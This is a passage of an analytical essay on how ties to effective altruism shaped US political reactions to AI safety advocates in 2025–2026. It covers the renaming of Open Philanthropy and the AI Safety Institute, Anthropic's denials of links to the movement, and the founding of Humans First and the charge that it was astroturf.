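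Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Trump thus extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons, though he could easily have rejected it as Biden's.

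Who gave the warning does not easily explain these changes. Xi had urged cooperation on AI safety, and in September Trump had been describing efforts to slow AI as a possible Chinese scheme. An agreement between two presidents may have suited him better than a law that binds American companies, because it takes away none of his power at home and he can call it a deal. He had also just lost an election in which data centres were unpopular, and had dined with Amodei in between. None of his statements committed him to a particular rule, so "joint guardrails" may mean very little.

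### Republicans who reject the warning from anyone

Some Republicans would reject the warning whoever gave it. Trump dismissed the September warnings after Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed them, and neither man is a Democrat's adviser or a leader of effective altruism. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. The two had since quarrelled, so Musk was not an ideal messenger, but if the movement's name had been the only problem, his support should have made Trump somewhat more receptive. Trump had been easier to alarm about AI before he returned to office. Rosenblatt and his colleagues noted in 2024 that he had described "super duper AI" as both plausible and frightening.

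His complaint about "the same people" shows why it can be difficult to separate the warning from those who give it. Someone who has predicted several disasters that didn't happen deserves less trust about the next one. But that argument applies only to predictions, and Obernolte was talking about a cyberattack that had already happened.

Free-market conservatives have a more consistent objection, which the analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute raised even against Trump's own order. They think that rules written for an uncertain danger are sure to harm competition. In Congress, they also have the president on their side. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more willing in September to regulate how companies develop AI, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they were far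 from consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. If Republican staff were waiting for the president's position in 2025, as Green-Lowe believed, many members were probably still waiting for his approval in 2026.

JD Vance rejected neither the warning nor the people who gave it. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns and was well known among effective altruists, but Vance did not mock him or bring up his associates. Vance took the danger seriously, but when Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, he was unwilling for it to do so alone. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI.

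## Whether dropping the label helps

AI safety advocates could do little about Trump's views on China, but they could rename their organisations, deny belonging to effective altruism or let conservatives speak for them. Several organisations took one of these steps in 2025 and 2026. Critics soon pointed to the old ties each time, though the criticism might have been worse if the organisations had done nothing.

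### Two new names

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a week after Fortune reported David Sacks's claim that its money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks can't have prompted the change. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the leadership debated a new name in February, hired a naming agency and showed staff the result in October.

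Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for changing its name were practical. It had begun to work with many donors, but outsiders still saw it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" no longer fit because the organisation had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert but had since stopped. The first reason is easy to believe, since other donors were giving large sums by 2025.

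Coefficient Giving didn't mention politics or effective altruism's reputation. FTX's collapse, Politico's articles and Ted Cruz's letters all came before February 2025, so its leaders may well have had them in mind, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Critics still recognized Coefficient Giving after it changed its name. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by a conservative watchdog group, listed both names in its profile of the organization. In 2026 The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacked it under its new name as the vehicle of a "leftist billionaire".

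Politics played a much clearer part in the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) introduced the institute under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as another sign that the administration put innovation first. Lutnick was rejecting Biden's approach to AI, and he didn't mention effective altruism.

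Much of the AI Safety Institute's work continued after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) described the centre as the industry's main contact in government for testing. MacKenzie, speaking for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

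CAISI is the best example of a new name that may have helped. A year after the renaming, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put it into law, which might have been harder for a body called a safety institute and associated with Biden. But the administration had also given it new priorities, and Collin Burns lost his job despite the new name. Republicans could also trust the name because their own side had chosen it, an advantage that an advocacy group renaming itself doesn't have.

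### Anthropic's denials

Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. In the same article Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

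Public records made these answers easy to attack. Wired pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband and a former head of Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic that January. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Anthropic hired him "quietly" and confirmed the hire only after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

Effective altruists themselves compiled much of the rest. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was then on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Somebody found Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism".

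Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, could hardly expect readers to believe that she knew little about effective altruism, though none of this proves that the Amodeis consider themselves effective altruists now. One effective altruist wrote that it would have been enough to acknowledge that the movement's principles motivate many people at Anthropic. He added that the evasion made him trust the company less to be honest when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee agreed that the quotations were misleading but sympathised with anyone whose old statements journalists were searching for hypocrisy.

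Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology but has no political affiliation. That answer is consistent with everything in the records, so an opponent can't refute it by finding another old document.

The denials don't seem to have reduced the attacks. In September 2026 a conservative site published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), and the memo that circulated in the White House the following week named both Amodeis as builders of the movement. By October, Anthropic had listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks for investors before its planned share sale, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Trump did invite him to dinner, but nobody has suggested that the denials were the reason.

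#### Critics who think the movement is too close to AI companies

Some of the people who distrust Anthropic most also didn't believe the denials, but have the opposite complaint. Émile Torres, the philosopher who helped coin "TESCREAL", calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres (2026) warns in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the share sale will send billions of dollars to the movement. This is plausible, because all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

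Effective altruists have raised a similar worry on their own forum. People who hope for Anthropic's money may hesitate to criticise the company or may favour policies that suit it, and a policymaker who knows this has good reason to discount their advice. Williams's call for "humanists" to take over appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also argued there that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

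A safety group that stops mentioning effective altruism to please Republicans does nothing to reassure these critics, who object to shared money and staff. The group could reassure them by refusing money from AI companies, but a Republican who dislikes Dustin Moskovitz would still object to grants from him.

### Humans First

The most ambitious attempt to recruit conservative messengers began at the Center for AI Safety. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, met Hendrycks and his colleague Oliver Zhang in 2025 and started discussing a popular movement with them that summer. Allen never believed AI would ruin everyone, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on.

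Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, another member of the Center's staff, incorporated the California group that became Humans First. The Center lent it money to start. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped arrange the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the group's conservative wing. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive wing.

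Humans First held town halls in Florida and other states in March. It supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. It also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, according to Spitfire News, which attended the town hall in Manhattan. Anthropic was one of the 11, which counts against any suggestion that the group was working for Anthropic.

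Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, Sacks posted an essay about Humans First by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called the group "a censorship power play". The post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

#### The astroturf charge

Schachtel made much the same case in The Dossier. He argued that effective altruism's donors are Bay Area progressives, so it needed to work through a group that conservatives wouldn't link to it. Zhang and Agarwal did not advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker. Their names were missing from the Humans First website, and the people on its early Instagram account were mostly staff of organisations aligned with effective altruism. He called Humans First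 "astroturf" and said it was built to control what AI systems may say.

He was right that the group did not start as a grassroots effort. One organisation created it and lent it money, and Kremer later told Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan. She wouldn't say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Its organisers told Spitfire News and NBC News about the Center's role, but a conservative who had seen only the website would not have known about it.

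Schachtel's claim that the group's conservative support was fake is weaker, and he partly gave it up. He allowed that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might sincerely fear AI, and wrote that the organisers had "harvested" these views rather than built them, which is how most political organising works. His claim about censorship has the least support, because the group campaigned on children's safety, political donations and later data centres, not on what chatbots may say about politics. Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group, so he had an interest of his own.

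Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The Center for AI Safety replied on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, "the better". The center had taken more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy, so this was bound to sound like another denial, though Hendrycks's essay suggests that he meant it.

Geoffrey Miller, the psychology professor who told the National Conservatism conference that superintelligence research should be shut down, took the opposite approach. On the day of Sacks's post, Miller wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was a conservative, an effective altruist and a member of Humans First. He was angry at what he considered a misrepresentation, and wanted effective altruists to "fight back harder" when senior officials smeared them.

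Miller is a counterexample to the idea that conservatives in the group must be hired or fooled. He also confirmed part of Schachtel's complaint, that effective altruists belonged to the group. He said he had no time for a detailed rebuttal and asked others for suggestions. One reader answered that the most effective defenders would be fair-minded people outside the movement, such as Dean Ball, who had once compiled his own list of "doomer" organisations.

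#### After the rebranding

In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the two sides were too different in language and methods to work as one group. According to Transformer, the criticism also played a significant part. McCoy has since left. The change also led Allen, the conservative whose ideas the group had started from, to leave, because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

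It didn't satisfy the critics. In June a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, objected that the group raised money through a progressive platform, and Marc Andreessen called this "concerning". In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to organise protests. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, had already compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. He was attacking her own record, so distance from effective altruism could not have prevented it.

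Kremer said that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months before, that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. That last claim may be true of direct gifts, but the Center received millions from Open Philanthropy between late 2022 and early 2024 and later lent money to Humans First. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, made the broader accusation that effective altruists had retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". It put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, which is so much more than the known grants for AI that it must include much other giving.

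Kremer still persuaded more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, to sign a letter in May asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Two weeks later Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The letter may not have influenced the order, since Mythos had already alarmed the White House, but few groups with open ties to effective altruism could have collected those signatures. Kremer was still meeting members of Congress in July. Transformer found that the criticism was mostly made on X and in private conversations in Washington.

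More than 30 people demonstrated against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that summer as part of Humans First's national day of protest. Those who spoke to Transformer's reporter knew little about the group beyond its name. They had come because of the data centre, and their politics ranged from left to right.

### Disclosure or distance

Ties to effective altruism can hurt an advocate whether or not she discloses them. If she does, her opponents have an excuse not to answer her. Transformer, for example, tells its readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. When it asked Leamer to comment on its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he replied with a list of the outlet's connections to the movement.

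If an advocate says nothing about her ties to effective altruism, someone may find them later and treat them as the real story. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first believed the news reports about Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in alarm, but then learned that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before joining OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had chosen his timing with help from a well-organised network. He still thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. Long-held beliefs are not evidence of a media plot, but learning about Coxon's past ties made Goertzel doubt a warning he had accepted.

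One reason for advocates to disclose their ties is that the ties are easy to discover. Anyone could have found the incorporation papers, grant records, pledge list and old wedding website in an afternoon. An advocate who expects exposure does better to describe the tie herself before an opponent does. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* applied this reasoning to Public First Action, whose only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic. Advocates are also in a weak position to criticise the industry's political money if they hide the sources of their own.

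Disclosure can also win some trust from a sceptical audience. After Miller appeared on *War Room* and spoke of "a prayer" for AI developers, a reader advised him to tell viewers plainly that he wasn't a Christian. The reader thought conservatives would always see him as an outsider but might accept him as one who understood them. Miller answered that he was already a credible insider on the right.

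Robinson has chosen openness for the movement as a whole. He told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to explain ideas "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. That may be a sign of health, but the movement needed to persuade people other than those who attended.

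There is also a good argument for separate organisations. Kremer said that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and conservatives were never going to trust a group run jointly with Harris supporters. Republican staff had also listened readily to advocates who came across as real conservatives. Many of the people involved have no connection to effective altruism, so introducing a mother worried about chatbots as part of Moskovitz's network would be misleading.

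Outsiders may see the separate groups as fronts for a single one, and each new organisation gives them another example to cite. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in Stanford's conservative student newspaper, describes political committees, charities, research nonprofits and advocacy groups as a single "sprawling network" behind a premeditated campaign.

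A group can reduce that danger by being independent in ways outsiders can check, such as finding its own donors, appointing its own board and disagreeing with its founders in public. Humans First has done some of this. It organised protests against data centres while Andy Masley, a prominent effective altruist, was publicly disputing common claims about how much water the centres use.

A group can also be independent and still disclose its ties. Humans First could have put its founders' employer and the size of the loan on its website in March, and still had Kremer lead the conservatives. Sacks would probably have attacked it anyway, but Schachtel would have had little to uncover. The organisers of Humans in Control, a newer cross-partisan group, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose *Advocacy* page lists it, so opponents can still hold the connection against them but can't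 claim to have exposed it.
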